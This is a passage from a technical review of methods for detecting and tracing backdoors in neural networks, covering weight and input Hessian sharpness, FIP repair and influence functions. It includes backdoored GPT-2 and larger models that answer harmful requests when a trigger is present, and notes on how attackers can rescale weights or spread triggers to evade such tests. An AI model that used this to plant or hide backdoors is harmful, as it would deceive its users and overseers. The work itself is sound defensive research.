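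Karim and colleagues, like many others, use the empirical Fisher matrix, which replaces the model's own answers in the definition of $F$ with the recorded ones. Its trace is the average squared length of the per-example gradients.

The empirical Fisher matrix can differ greatly from the Hessian and the true Fisher matrix. In a logistic regression that gives an input $x$ a probability $p$ of belonging to the target class, the input contributes a multiple of $xx^\top$ to each matrix. The multiplier is $p(1-p)$ for the Hessian and the true Fisher matrix. For the empirical matrix, it is $(1-p)^2$ if the recorded label is the target class and $p^2$ otherwise.

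| Probability of the target class | Recorded label | Hessian and true Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Target | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | Target | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.999 | Other class | 0.001 | 0.998 |

The last two rows describe a triggered input that the model has learned, once with the attacker's label and once with the true label. Changing the label doesn't affect the true Fisher matrix, but it changes the empirical Fisher matrix by a factor of about a million.

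### The argument for a sharper minimum

A clean model learns from one distribution, images with their correct labels. A backdoored model also has to fit triggered images with the attacker's label. Karim and colleagues argue that fitting both distributions leads training to a sharper minimum. They had conjectured this in an earlier paper, *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023).

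Their main experiments train PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 250 epochs (passes through the data) with 14 attacks. The poison rate is 10% for attacks that change the label. They report 80% for two attacks that keep correct labels, presumably 80% of the target class, since that class makes up only a tenth of the data. They compute the Hessian from a single batch of 200 images.

For the eight attacks in their results table, the largest eigenvalue ranged from 514 to 718. The figures below are for four of these attacks. ANP is an earlier repair method that removes the neurons where a small change affects the model most, and FIP is the method Karim and colleagues propose.

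| Attack | $\lambda_{\max}$ with the backdoor | After ANP | After FIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed patch) | 574 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| Blend (faint pattern over the image) | 716 | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| Trojan | 616 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Dynamic (varies with the input) | 564 | 11.3 | 1.2 |

All four backdoors worked every time before the repair. They worked less than 9% of the time after repair with ANP and less than 3% of the time after repair with FIP.

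The table has no row for a clean model, but plots show the largest eigenvalues of four backdoored models rising well above a clean model's after about 100 epochs. This is direct evidence for the claim, though it does not show how much $\lambda_{\max}$ varies among clean models, which we would need to know to build a detector.

The large drop after repair is weaker evidence than it looks, because fine-tuning on clean images might lower the sharpness of any model. In the 2023 paper, ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network lowered $\lambda_{\max}$ from 574 to 4.4 for BadNets. Fine-tuning a clean model in the same way and measuring the drop would be a useful control, but the tables in the two papers do not include one.

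The figures after repair also need independent confirmation. The 2023 paper's method changes only the last layer, while FIP changes weights throughout the network. Yet for all four attacks above, the eigenvalues, traces and attack success rates in the two papers match to the last printed digit, though most of the accuracies differ.

### What the theorem establishes

Karim and colleagues support their measurements with a theorem about Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a gradient is the smallest number $K$ such that moving the weights by a distance $d$ never changes the gradient by more than $Kd$. Let $K_c$ be this constant for the loss on clean images and $K_b$ for the loss on triggered ones. The theorem states that the overall loss of a backdoored model has the constant $K_b$ and that $K_c < K_b$. An earlier result gives

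$$\sup_\theta \lambda_{\max}\big(H(\theta)\big) \le K,$$

and from this the researchers infer that the backdoored model is sharper.

They largely assume the key step, $K_c < K_b$, rather than prove it. They argue in words that a small change to a few sensitive weights would make the model ignore the trigger. The gradient on a triggered image, computed with its true label, would then fall from large to small, while the gradient on clean images would hardly change. They give no calculation to show that such a small change exists. In Khilar's language models, the backdoor survived resetting any four consecutive layers, so a backdoor does not always depend on only a few weights.

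Even if the argument holds for one pair of weight settings, it does not show which constant is larger, because each constant is a maximum over all pairs. Suppose that between two settings the gradient changes at a rate of 3 on triggered images and 1 on clean images. If the clean gradient changes at a rate of 10 between another pair, $K_c$ is at least 10, and $K_b$ may still be only 3.

A larger constant would not imply a sharper minimum anyway, since it is an upper bound over all possible weights. Compare two losses for a single weight $w$ between −2 and 2:

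- $5w^2$ has a curvature of 10 everywhere, so its constant is 10.
- $w^2 + w^4$ has a curvature of $2 + 12w^2$, which is 2 at the minimum and 50 at the ends, so its constant is 50.

The loss with the larger constant has the flatter minimum. The constants also cannot distinguish two models with the same design. They depend on the data and the set of possible weights, so a clean and a backdoored PreActResNet18 have the same constants when an investigator measures both on the same images.

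The measurements do not fit the proof's explanation very well either. Karim and colleagues attribute the instability to triggered images with wrong training labels. Two of the eight attacks keep correct labels and so have no such images, yet one of them had the largest eigenvalue of the eight, 718, and the other had the smallest, 514.

The data are also a problem. The 2024 paper says its analysis uses the training images with their true labels, including the triggered ones. A backdoored model misclassifies the triggered images by design, so its weights are not at a minimum of the loss on this data. An investigator who does not know the trigger could not repeat the measurement. The 2023 paper says it used the clean training set but reports the same eigenvalues for the backdoored models, so it is unclear which data produced them.

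### Sharpness can change when the model does not

The two-weight model returns the same output for $a = b = 1$ as for $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, since the product is 1 in both cases. The loss is zero for both settings, and the largest eigenvalue at any such minimum is $a^2 + b^2$:

| $a$ | $b$ | Output for input $x$ | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $x$ | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | $x$ | 100.01 |

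An investigator who judged the models by sharpness would treat the second as fifty times more suspicious, although both give the same output for every input. The Fisher matrix has the same problem, because it equals the Hessian at both points if the model's output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1.

The same thing can happen in large networks, many of which use neurons that pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. An attacker can also lower the measured sharpness. If a normalisation step rescales a layer's output to a standard size, multiplying that layer's weights by 10 has practically no effect on the predictions but divides the curvature with respect to those weights by 100.

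Ordinary training choices, such as the step size, also affect sharpness. Near a minimum, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance along an eigenvector by $1 - \eta\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step takes the weights further away. With a step size of 0.1, training can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), where each step would multiply the distance by about −9. Two clean models trained with different step sizes can therefore differ in sharpness, so a suspect model needs to be compared with clean models trained with the same settings.

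### A well-learned trigger adds little curvature

Fitting triggered images does not necessarily increase curvature, because the model may fit them very easily. In logistic regression, an example with predicted probability $p$ contributes $p(1-p)$ times the outer product of its input with itself to the Hessian. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the model is undecided ($p = 0.5$), but only about 0.001 for a triggered example that the model assigns to the target class with probability 0.999.

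Suppose that all inputs have length 1, that the model gives ordinary examples a probability of 0.9 for their correct class, and that 10% of the training data is poisoned. Each ordinary example contributes 0.09 to the trace, and each poisoned example contributes 0.001. The average over the poisoned training set is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.081, compared with 0.09 for clean data, so the backdoor makes the loss slightly flatter in this example.

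*A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) tested logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Poisoning raised the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian only slightly, but it had a much larger effect on the Hessian with respect to the input, which measures the response to changes in the image.

A deep network can behave differently because the factor $p(1-p)$ multiplies the squared gradient of the model's score for the class, and a trigger may have an unusually strong effect on that score. To offset a factor of 250, the trigger would have to make the gradient about 16 times as long. Whether it does can vary with the attack and the network, so it has to be measured.

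### Other measurements disagree

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, measured sharpness on 1,024 random images, separately for clean and triggered data. On clean data, which a defender is likely to have, most backdoored models were at relatively flat points. The model backdoored with WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, was an exception, with a largest eigenvalue of 176.

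On triggered data, the sharpness of the loss depended on the attack. With several fixed triggers, the loss was even flatter than on clean data, as expected from the logistic regression example. With triggers that vary from input to input, the loss could be very sharp. It was also very sharp for BadNets, whose trigger is a fixed patch.

In *BackdoorBench*, models generally became sharper after repair, especially with ANP. Karim and colleagues report the opposite effect, with ANP lowering the largest eigenvalue from hundreds to about 10. *BackdoorBench* also cautions that measurements of repaired models on triggered data are meaningless, because the repaired weights are no longer at a minimum for those data.

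The two studies are hard to compare because their sharpness values differ in scale. A value of 176 counts as very sharp in one, while the lowest value for a backdoored model in the other is 514. The studies used different numbers of images and possibly different training settings. An investigator cannot apply a threshold from either study to a new model.

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) reports that backdoors written directly into the weights often had lower curvature than backdoors learned from poisoned data. But the measurements are noisy. Each was repeated 100 times, on 128 random images each time, and for seven of the ten averages on triggered images, the standard deviation is larger than the average. One average is 1.21 with a standard deviation of 17.82, which is possible only if some of the 100 values were negative, so the weights were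 not at a minimum of the loss for those images.

On clean images, the two kinds of backdoor gave similar values in most cases, such as 30.9 and 33.9 for a square trigger on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Clean-data values were between 1.3 and 2.8 for the MNIST models and between 30 and 36 for the SVHN models. The dataset and network width therefore affected the values far more than the method of planting the backdoor did. Hong and colleagues include no clean models in these tables, so the results don't show whether a backdoor raises curvature.

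The largest eigenvalue may also miss a backdoor because it describes only one direction. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) examined a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. The network classified shrunken MNIST digits, and its backdoor worked 97.6% of the time. About 1% of the directions, 127 in total, accounted for 90% of the curvature. The weight change that implemented the backdoor lay mostly outside these directions, in flat ones. The paper cautions that larger models may behave differently.

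*CLIBE* (2024) takes low curvature as a sign of a backdoor. It checks language classifiers for backdoors whose triggers are not fixed words. It changes the weights until the model assigns a set of texts to a suspected target label. In a backdoored model, there should already be nearby weights that produce this label with high confidence. The researchers tested this idea by summing the squares of the 1,771,776 eigenvalues of the Hessian for the changed weights. After the forced change, the backdoored model had significantly smaller eigenvalues than the clean one. This does not directly contradict Karim and colleagues, who measured models without forcing such a change, but it means detectors cannot assume that backdoored models are sharper in general.

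### FIP repairs models but does not detect backdoors

FIP stands for Fisher Information guided Purification. It takes a suspect model and a small set of clean examples, 500 images for CIFAR-10, and continues training to minimise

$$L(\theta) + \eta_F \operatorname{Tr}(F) + \frac{\eta_r}{2} \sum_i \bar F_{ii}\, (\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2.$$

The loss $L$ keeps the model accurate on the clean images. The trace of the Fisher matrix penalises sharpness. The final sum keeps the weights close to their original values $\bar\theta$, with a larger penalty for changing weights that matter more for clean predictions. The method measures this importance with the diagonal of $\bar F$, the Fisher matrix of the original model on the clean images. The constants $\eta_F$ and $\eta_r$ set the strength of the two penalties.

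Karim and colleagues would prefer to penalise $\lambda_{\max}$ directly, but computing it at every step takes too long. They use the trace of $F$ because

$$\lambda_{\max}(H) \le \operatorname{Tr}(H) \approx \operatorname{Tr}(F).$$

Neither step always holds. The inequality requires the eigenvalues other than the largest to sum to at least zero. At $a = b = 2$, the two-weight model's Hessian has eigenvalues of 11 and −3, so its trace is 8, less than the largest eigenvalue. The approximation can fail because the researchers use the empirical Fisher matrix. At $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, the model fits its data exactly, so its gradient and the empirical trace are both zero, although $\lambda_{\max}$ is about 100. In practice, the penalty favours weights that give a small gradient on each clean image.

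A faster version splits each weight matrix into directions (singular vectors) and their strengths (singular values), then trains only the strengths. For one convolutional layer, this cuts the number of trained values from 819,200 to 256. Repairing a CIFAR-10 model takes about 21 seconds, compared with 92 seconds when the method trains all the weights.

FIP is an effective repair in these tests. Across the 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, it lowered the attack success rate by 96 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by 2.3 points. However, most of the effect does not come from the sharpness penalty. Karim and colleagues also ran the method without it on eight attacks. Averaged over those attacks, the success rate was:

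- 99.7% before repair
- 4.6% after repair without the sharpness penalty
- 1.5% after repair with it

Continued training on clean images therefore removes most of the backdoor, and the penalty adds a smaller improvement. So FIP's success is not strong evidence that sharpness caused the backdoor or that a defender could use sharpness to find one.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the method and penalises sharpness while planting a BadNets backdoor. With the weakest penalty, the backdoor still worked 96% of the time and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. With the strongest, it worked 76% of the time. FIP repaired these models too, reducing attack success to 7% or less. The result is discouraging for sharpness-based detectors, because an attacker can make a model smoother and keep most of the backdoor's strength.

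FIP does not detect whether a model has a backdoor. It has no score or threshold, and it does not identify a trigger or any poisoned examples. A defender can use it as a precaution, but it treats clean models the same way as backdoored ones, and it lowered the accuracy of a clean CIFAR-10 model from 95.2% to 94.1%.

### Fisher information as a detector

There is little direct evidence on whether Fisher information can detect backdoors. Khilar used it only in the failed attempt to replace the clean reference models. *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* uses it to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that may have no backdoor. The paper treats a Fisher matrix of large magnitude as a sign of unusual data and estimates that magnitude without computing the whole matrix.

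This approach may not transfer to backdoors. A triggered input looks unusual to a person, but a backdoored model has learned the trigger thoroughly and often classifies the input with high confidence. In the logistic regression example, the triggered input's Fisher information was 250 times smaller than that of an uncertain input, so a detector that flags high values would miss it.

*Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) comes closer to a backdoor detector. It proposes computing a ratio of Fisher traces for each batch of candidate training data, and hypothesizes that poisoned datasets will have significantly lower ratios. It relies on Karim and colleagues for the claim that backdoored models are sharper, and provides no independent support for it.

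If the prediction is right, such a detector would still have to separate poisoned examples from easy ones. Ordinary examples that a model has learned well also have a low Fisher trace, even in clean data, because the model is confident about them.

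## Sharpness in the input: how the loss reacts to small input changes

Weight sharpness can differ between two models that behave identically. The input Hessian avoids this problem. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed, and it measures how the loss curves as the pixels of an image change. In the two-weight model, the loss on an input $x$ is $\tfrac12(abx-y)^2$, so its second derivative with respect to $x$ is $(ab)^2$. This equals 1 for both $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ and $(a, b) = (10, 0.1)$. More generally, models that give the same output for every input have the same input Hessian.

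The input Hessian is also far smaller than the parameter Hessian. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so its Hessian has about 9.4 million entries instead of more than 100 trillion.

In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn proposed this matrix as a test for backdoors. A second-order approximation is reliable only for small steps. A trigger is a small step in the input that changes the loss a lot, so its effect should show up in the derivatives with respect to the input. Retraining on poisoned data, however, can move the weights a long way, even in linear regression, so the curvature around the weights may not describe the poison's effect.

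*Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) had already measured input curvature for individual training images, but along the direction of a known trigger, whereas a detector has to find that direction itself.

### How large the spike should be

We add a trigger $\delta$, which changes $s$ pixels by $a$ each, to an image that the model classifies correctly with a loss close to zero.

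1. The model now gives the target class a probability of $1-r$. Assume that it spreads the residual probability $r$ evenly over the other $K-1$ classes, one of which is the correct class. The loss rises by $D = -\ln\frac{r}{K-1} = \ln(K-1) - \ln r$.
2. To second order, the rise is $D \approx \delta^\top g + \tfrac12 \delta^\top H_x \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient and $H_x$ the Hessian with respect to the input. Granziol and Flynn drop the gradient term, which is small in a model trained to resist small input changes.
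3. The squared length of the trigger is $a^2 s$. If the trigger lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then $D = \tfrac12\lambda a^2 s$.

The trigger should therefore produce an eigenvalue of

$$\lambda \approx \frac{2D}{a^2 s}.$$

(The paper writes $\alpha$ for both $r$ and $a$, which are unrelated.) This is useful even if the trigger is not an eigenvector. Since $\delta^\top H_x\delta$ is at most the largest eigenvalue times the squared length of $\delta$, the largest eigenvalue is at least $2D/(a^2 s)$.

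With ten classes and a residual probability of 0.01, $D$ is ln 9 + ln 100, or about 6.8.

| Trigger | Pixel strength $a$ | Squared length $a^2 s$ | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 100 pixels | 1 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 100 faint pixels | 0.2 | 4 | 3.4 |

Spreading a trigger over 100 pixels at full strength makes its eigenvalue 25 times smaller, so the eigenvalue could be lost among those of any clean model. If the attacker also makes the pixels fainter, the eigenvalue stands out again. To evade this test, an attacker needs a trigger that is both large and strong, which a person is more likely to notice.

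The second step is the weak one, because a trigger often changes the input too much for the approximation to hold. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, and a trigger lowers it to 0.01. The true loss on the triggered image is about 4.6, but the approximation from the gradient and curvature at the original image gives about 0.08, because a confident model's loss is nearly flat there. The estimate can work only if the investigator averages over many images, including some that the model is unsure about. Granziol and Flynn did find that a quadratic fitted the loss along the trigger direction well for a linear classifier on MNIST.

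### Trigger pixels in linear models

Logistic regression shows why the input Hessian can react when the weight Hessian does not. For an input $x$ with predicted probability $p$ and a model with weights $w$, the two matrices are

$$H_w = p(1-p)\,xx^\top, \qquad H_x = p(1-p)\,ww^\top.$$

Poisoning changes a few pixels of some inputs, so it has little effect on $xx^\top$. It has a large effect on $ww^\top$, because the model needs big weights on those few pixels to override the rest of the image. Suppose the trigger has to shift the model's score by 12, and the squares of the ordinary weights add up to 1. Four trigger pixels need a weight of 3 each, which adds 36 to the sum of squares. A hundred pixels need only 0.12 each, which adds 1.44. The ratio of these two increases is again 25, this time without a second-order approximation.

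In linear regression the input Hessian is simply $\beta\beta^\top$, where $\beta$ is the vector of coefficients. Granziol and Flynn treat the trigger as a new feature $x_{\text{new}}$ that they add to an existing regression. Its coefficient is

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \frac{x_{\text{new}}^\top e}{x_{\text{new}}^\top (I-P)\, x_{\text{new}}},$$

where $e$ contains the errors of a model that cannot see the trigger, and $(I-P)x_{\text{new}}$ is the part of the trigger that the other pixels cannot predict. Poisoned labels make no sense without the trigger, so the errors are large and the coefficient is too. With 10% of MNIST poisoned, the formula predicted that a one-pixel trigger would lower the mean squared error by 0.8504, and retraining gave the same figure to four decimal places. This is an exact identity for least squares, so the match confirms the algebra and says little about deep networks.

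The researchers also analysed regression on random noise with labels of 1 and −1, where a share $\theta$ of the examples (the poison rate) carries a trigger of length $t$ and the label 1. As the poison rate rises, the coefficients point more towards the trigger. Attack success grows in proportion to the poison rate at first and then levels off. Without regularisation, the average score of a triggered input should be $t^2\theta/(1+t^2\theta)$, which for $t = 2$ is 0.04 at a rate of 1% and 0.29 at 10%. The paper's formula gives twice this value, so a very strong trigger would score close to 2 although its label in training was 1. This looks like an error in the derivation, but it does not change the shape of the curve.

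### In deep networks, the attack works before the spike appears

Granziol and Flynn's clearest result comes from a linear classifier on MNIST. They put a 2 × 2 patch on 10% of the images of the digits 1 to 9 and labelled those images 0. The backdoor worked 79.8% of the time, and test accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 87.8%. The patch was plainly visible in the top eigenvector of the input Hessian, and the second eigenvector looked like a clean model's top eigenvector.

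The signs of a backdoor are less clear in larger networks. On CIFAR-10, in a 110-layer residual network, the spike disappeared at poison rates where the backdoor still worked. At one learning rate, poisoning only 0.1% of the data gave a 77% attack success rate. On ImageNet (1.2 million photographs), the top eigenvector of an 18-layer network located the trigger even less precisely. With 30% of CIFAR-100 poisoned, traces of the trigger were spread over many eigenvectors.

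*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) confirmed the delay on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that the trigger can move from one eigenvector to another. The figures below are for CIFAR-10. An overlap of 1 means the eigenvector matches the trigger exactly.

| Training | Poison rate | Eigenvector closest to the trigger | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | First | 0.50 |
| Ordinary | 2% | Second | 0.38 |
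| Ordinary | 3% | First | 0.50 |
| With a penalty on input gradients | 0.8% | Third | 0.67 |
| With a penalty on input gradients | 1% | Second | 0.94 |
| With a penalty on input gradients | 2% | First | 0.95 |

An investigator who looks only at the top eigenvector would miss some of these triggers. Random crops and flips during training may also make the trigger appear in the eigenvector at a different place from where the attacker put it. A warping attack, which is hard to see in the images, was easier to find. At a poison rate of 0.1%, it left a grid pattern in the top eigenvector.

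Granziol explains the delay with kernel regression, a model that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. Similarity falls off with distance over a length scale $\ell$. If a triggered input lies at a distance $r$ from the poisoned training examples (here $r$ is a distance, no longer a probability) and the poison changes its prediction by $\Delta f$, the spike at that input is

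$$\Lambda = \frac{r^2}{\ell^4}(\Delta f)^2.$$

With $\ell = 1$ and $\Delta f = 1$, the spike is 0.25 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.0025 at a distance of 0.05. The spike is smaller at the shorter distance because the poison creates a peak in the prediction, and the slope at a peak is zero. Granziol concludes that spectral tests provably cannot detect backdoors of this kind.

The formula doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it describes the slope only at the triggered input. The prediction still has to change somewhere between the clean image and the triggered one, so the path between them cannot be flat all the way along. A defender who does not know the trigger measures at clean images anyway. In theory, curvature can be absent at the triggered input, and in the experiments it is often too weak at other points as well.

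### From an eigenvector to a detector

The procedure needs the model's weights and a set of labelled images. In some of Granziol's tests, all the images were clean, so a defender who has downloaded the model but has no poisoned images could use the procedure.

1. Average the input Hessian over the dataset and find its leading eigenvectors with the Lanczos algorithm, a relative of power iteration that keeps the earlier vectors and so finds several eigenvectors at once. Granziol's code uses ten rounds.
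2. Display the leading eigenvectors as images and look for a compact bright patch or another artificial pattern. On MNIST, the brightest pixels of the poisoned model's eigenvector stood out sharply from the rest, while those of the clean model did not.

Neither paper sets a threshold for calling a model backdoored or reports a false-positive rate, so we don't know how often a clean model's top eigenvector would look suspicious. Computing the overlaps in the table also requires knowing the trigger. An investigator who doesn't know it would have to recognise an unfamiliar pattern by eye or compare the spectrum with those of many clean models.

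The eigenvector can help with repair even without a threshold. Granziol and Flynn blurred each MNIST image around the ten brightest pixels of the top eigenvector. The poisoned model then gave 86.8% of triggered images the same label as a clean model did, and its accuracy did not fall on images it had already classified correctly.

Granziol instead penalises large input gradients during training. In one set of runs with 2% of the data poisoned, the strongest penalty held attack success to 6.6%, compared with 82% for a penalty a tenth as strong, but clean accuracy was 75% instead of 81%. Training five times as long with the strongest penalty raised attack success to 71%.

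### Can the weight Hessian reveal poisoning?

Granziol and Flynn claim that the weight Hessian cannot measure poisoning. In linear regression, this Hessian is the sum of $xx^\top$ over the training inputs. It does not depend on the labels, and a small trigger on a few images hardly changes it. Granziol and Flynn also saw essentially no difference between the weight Hessians of clean and poisoned deep networks on CIFAR images. Karim and colleagues, by contrast, found that backdoored networks were much sharper than clean ones.

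One assumption behind the disagreement is that the trigger is small, which is true of the pixels but often false deeper in the network. In the experiments of Tran and colleagues, the poisoned representations entering the final layer lay four or more standard deviations from the clean ones. With a squared loss, the weight Hessian of that layer is the sum of $hh^\top$ over the representations $h$, so the shift that the spectral filter detects would also appear in the Hessian. The argument from linear regression therefore does not rule out a trace of the backdoor in the weights of a deep network, and Granziol and Flynn acknowledge that their theory does not extend to deep architectures.

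The choice of labels also matters. If Karim and colleagues used the true labels of the triggered images, the model's errors on those images add a term to a deep network's weight Hessian that is absent for a linear model. The two groups also used different networks and triggers, so their measurements could both be right. The conflicting results make the weight Hessian an unreliable test for poisoning, but the claim that it *cannot* reveal poisoning is too strong.

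### Text has no small steps

An attacker can change a pixel slightly, but tokens are discrete, so an attacker can only replace one with another. A language model's loss does have derivatives with respect to the token embeddings, but they describe small movements to vectors that usually belong to no token. The local curvature may give no information about the loss after a token is replaced. Inserting a trigger also shifts the later tokens, so the clean and triggered prompts no longer match position by position. The original reason for preferring the input, that the trigger is a small change, therefore doesn't apply to language models.

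Granziol and Flynn tried the method on only one language model, the small and early GPT-2. They trained it to answer harmful questions if the prompt contained the password "masterofthemanor" and to refuse otherwise. They then ranked tokens by the size of their component in the top eigenvector. The password's five tokens ranked between 30,311th and 48,693rd in a clean model and between 57th and 97th in the poisoned one. Despite this large rise, their values were still tiny, at most 0.016, compared with 0.63 for a hyphen, 0.58 for "assium" and 0.16 for "chemicals". Someone reading down the list would learn about the payload (recipes for explosives) before the trigger. If the clean model had never seen the password, some of the rise may also come simply from seeing it in training, as with Khilar's decoys.

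The way an attacker trains the model can also remove the local signal. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) examined a hate-speech classifier with a sentence as its trigger. After aggressive training, the loss was nearly flat in a wide region around the true trigger, so the gradient gave a search little guidance. The gradients were informative after moderate or very light training. But after very light training, the loss at the trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search might reach the trigger without identifying it.

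Hughes and colleagues tested a related statistic on much larger language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first measure how strongly a model's representation of a prompt points towards a behaviour such as refusal. They then compute a mixed second derivative of this quantity, once with respect to the input and once with respect to the weights, and take the largest singular value, $\sigma_1$. For a candidate string $c$, the score is

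$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}.$$

Here a trigger should lower the value, because it routes the computation around the refusal mechanism. In the model with the Biden backdoor, phrases for Trump and Obama gave ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. Many other strings can also make a model comply with harmful requests, but most of these had ratios above 0.80. Keeping only the candidates below 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and nearly none of the planted ones. The paper also gives 0.70 as its cutoff, so the threshold needs testing on new models.

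The statistic can only sort candidates that the investigator already has. Hughes and colleagues supplied a list of about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger. When they instead searched for the trigger with three gradient-based methods, none ever recovered it.

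## Influence functions: from a triggered output to the poisoned examples

Unknown triggers are hard to find, but sometimes a user stumbles on one and reports a strange output. An investigator who has the training data can then look for the examples that caused that output. The direct method is to delete one example, retrain the model, check whether the output changes, and repeat for every example. With 50,000 examples, this takes 50,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the same changes from gradients at the trained weights, without retraining. Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

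### Deriving the estimate

Suppose training has found the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best weights become

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \Big[\frac1N \sum_{j=1}^N L(z_j, \theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)\Big].$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, whatever the value of $\epsilon$:

$$\frac1N \sum_{j=1}^N \nabla L(z_j, \theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

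Differentiate this with respect to $\epsilon$ and then set $\epsilon$ to zero. The sum changes only because the weights move, which contributes the Hessian $H$ of the average loss times $d\theta/d\epsilon$. The other term contributes $\nabla L(z)$. The two must cancel, so

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

The investigator wants to know how some score $f$ changes, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on $f$ is

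$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for language models. Deleting an example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted change in $f$ is $-I_f(z)/N$.

For a triggered output, $f$ can be the log-probability of the payload. This is minus the test loss, with the payload as the recorded answer, so the two minus signs cancel:

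$$I(z) = \nabla L_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z).$$

A large positive value means that more weight on $z$ would make the payload more likely. The investigator needs to compute $H^{-1}\nabla L_{\text{test}}$ only once per output, then one gradient and one dot product for each training example.

### How the inverse Hessian changes the ranking

In a simple example, a model has one weight for an ordinary feature and one for a trigger. Nearly every training example contains the ordinary feature, so the loss has a high curvature of 100 along its weight. Few examples contain the trigger, so the curvature along its weight is only 1. The triggered test input has the gradient (0.5, 1). A poisoned example has the gradient (0.1, 0.2), which is small because the model has already learned that example. A clean example that is hard to fit has the gradient (2, 0).

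| Training example | Gradient | Dot product with the test gradient | With the inverse Hessian | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.2005 | 1.00 |
| Clean | (2, 0) | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

The dot product ranks the clean example first because that example's gradient is long. The inverse Hessian divides each part of the product by the curvature in that direction. The clean example then scores 0.5 × 2 / 100, or 0.01, and the poisoned one scores 0.5 × 0.1 / 100 + 1 × 0.2 / 1, or about 0.20. Upweighting the clean example would barely change the ordinary weight, because so many other examples constrain it. Little else constrains the trigger's weight, so upweighting the poisoned example can change it much more.

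This reversal requires the trigger's direction to be flat. If the two curvatures were swapped, the poisoned example would score 0.052 and the clean one 1.0. Since measurements of sharpness in backdoored networks conflict, an investigator cannot assume that the direction is flat.

### Renormalised influence

Dividing each gradient by its length also ranks the poisoned example first. The dot product then becomes cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, and here the poisoned gradient points in exactly the same direction as the test gradient. Hammoudeh and Lowd's renormalised influence (2022) uses this idea to trace an observed attack to its training data. Normalising helps because a model often fits its poisoned examples very well by the end of training, which makes their gradients short and their ordinary influence scores too low.

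However, normalising cannot replace the inverse Hessian. Suppose the test gradient is (2, 1), so that the output depends more on ordinary features. Cosine similarity then ranks the clean example first, with 0.89 against 0.80 for the poisoned one, whereas the inverse Hessian ranks the poisoned example first, with 0.20 against 0.04. Normalising can also promote irrelevant examples. If the test gradient is (1, 2), a clean example with the gradient (0.001, 0.002) has a cosine similarity of 1, although deleting it would change almost nothing.

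### Damping and EK-FAC

A Hessian with a zero eigenvalue, like that of the two-weight model in the section on sharpness, has no inverse. Very small eigenvalues are nearly as troublesome. If an eigenvalue is 0.0001, the inverse multiplies everything in its direction, including noise, by 10,000. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue by using $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ in place of $H^{-1}$. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the multiplier falls from 10,000 to about 99.

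Too much damping removes the benefit of the Hessian. In the worked example, the poisoned example still scores higher than the clean one at a damping of $\lambda = 10$ (0.019 versus 0.009). The order reverses at about $\lambda = 25$, and at $\lambda = 100$ the clean example scores higher (0.0050 versus 0.0022). As $\lambda$ grows further, the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product.

The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian. A single layer that maps 4,096 inputs to 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. Luo and colleagues use EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), a 2018 method that Grosse and colleagues applied to large language models in 2023. EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with an approximation of the Fisher matrix and treats each layer separately. The gradient for each weight matrix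 is again a sum of outer products $g h^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output and $h$ is the layer's input.

1. Run the model on a sample of data and compute two averages for each layer, $A$ of $hh^\top$ and $G$ of $gg^\top$. For the layer above, each has about 17 million entries.
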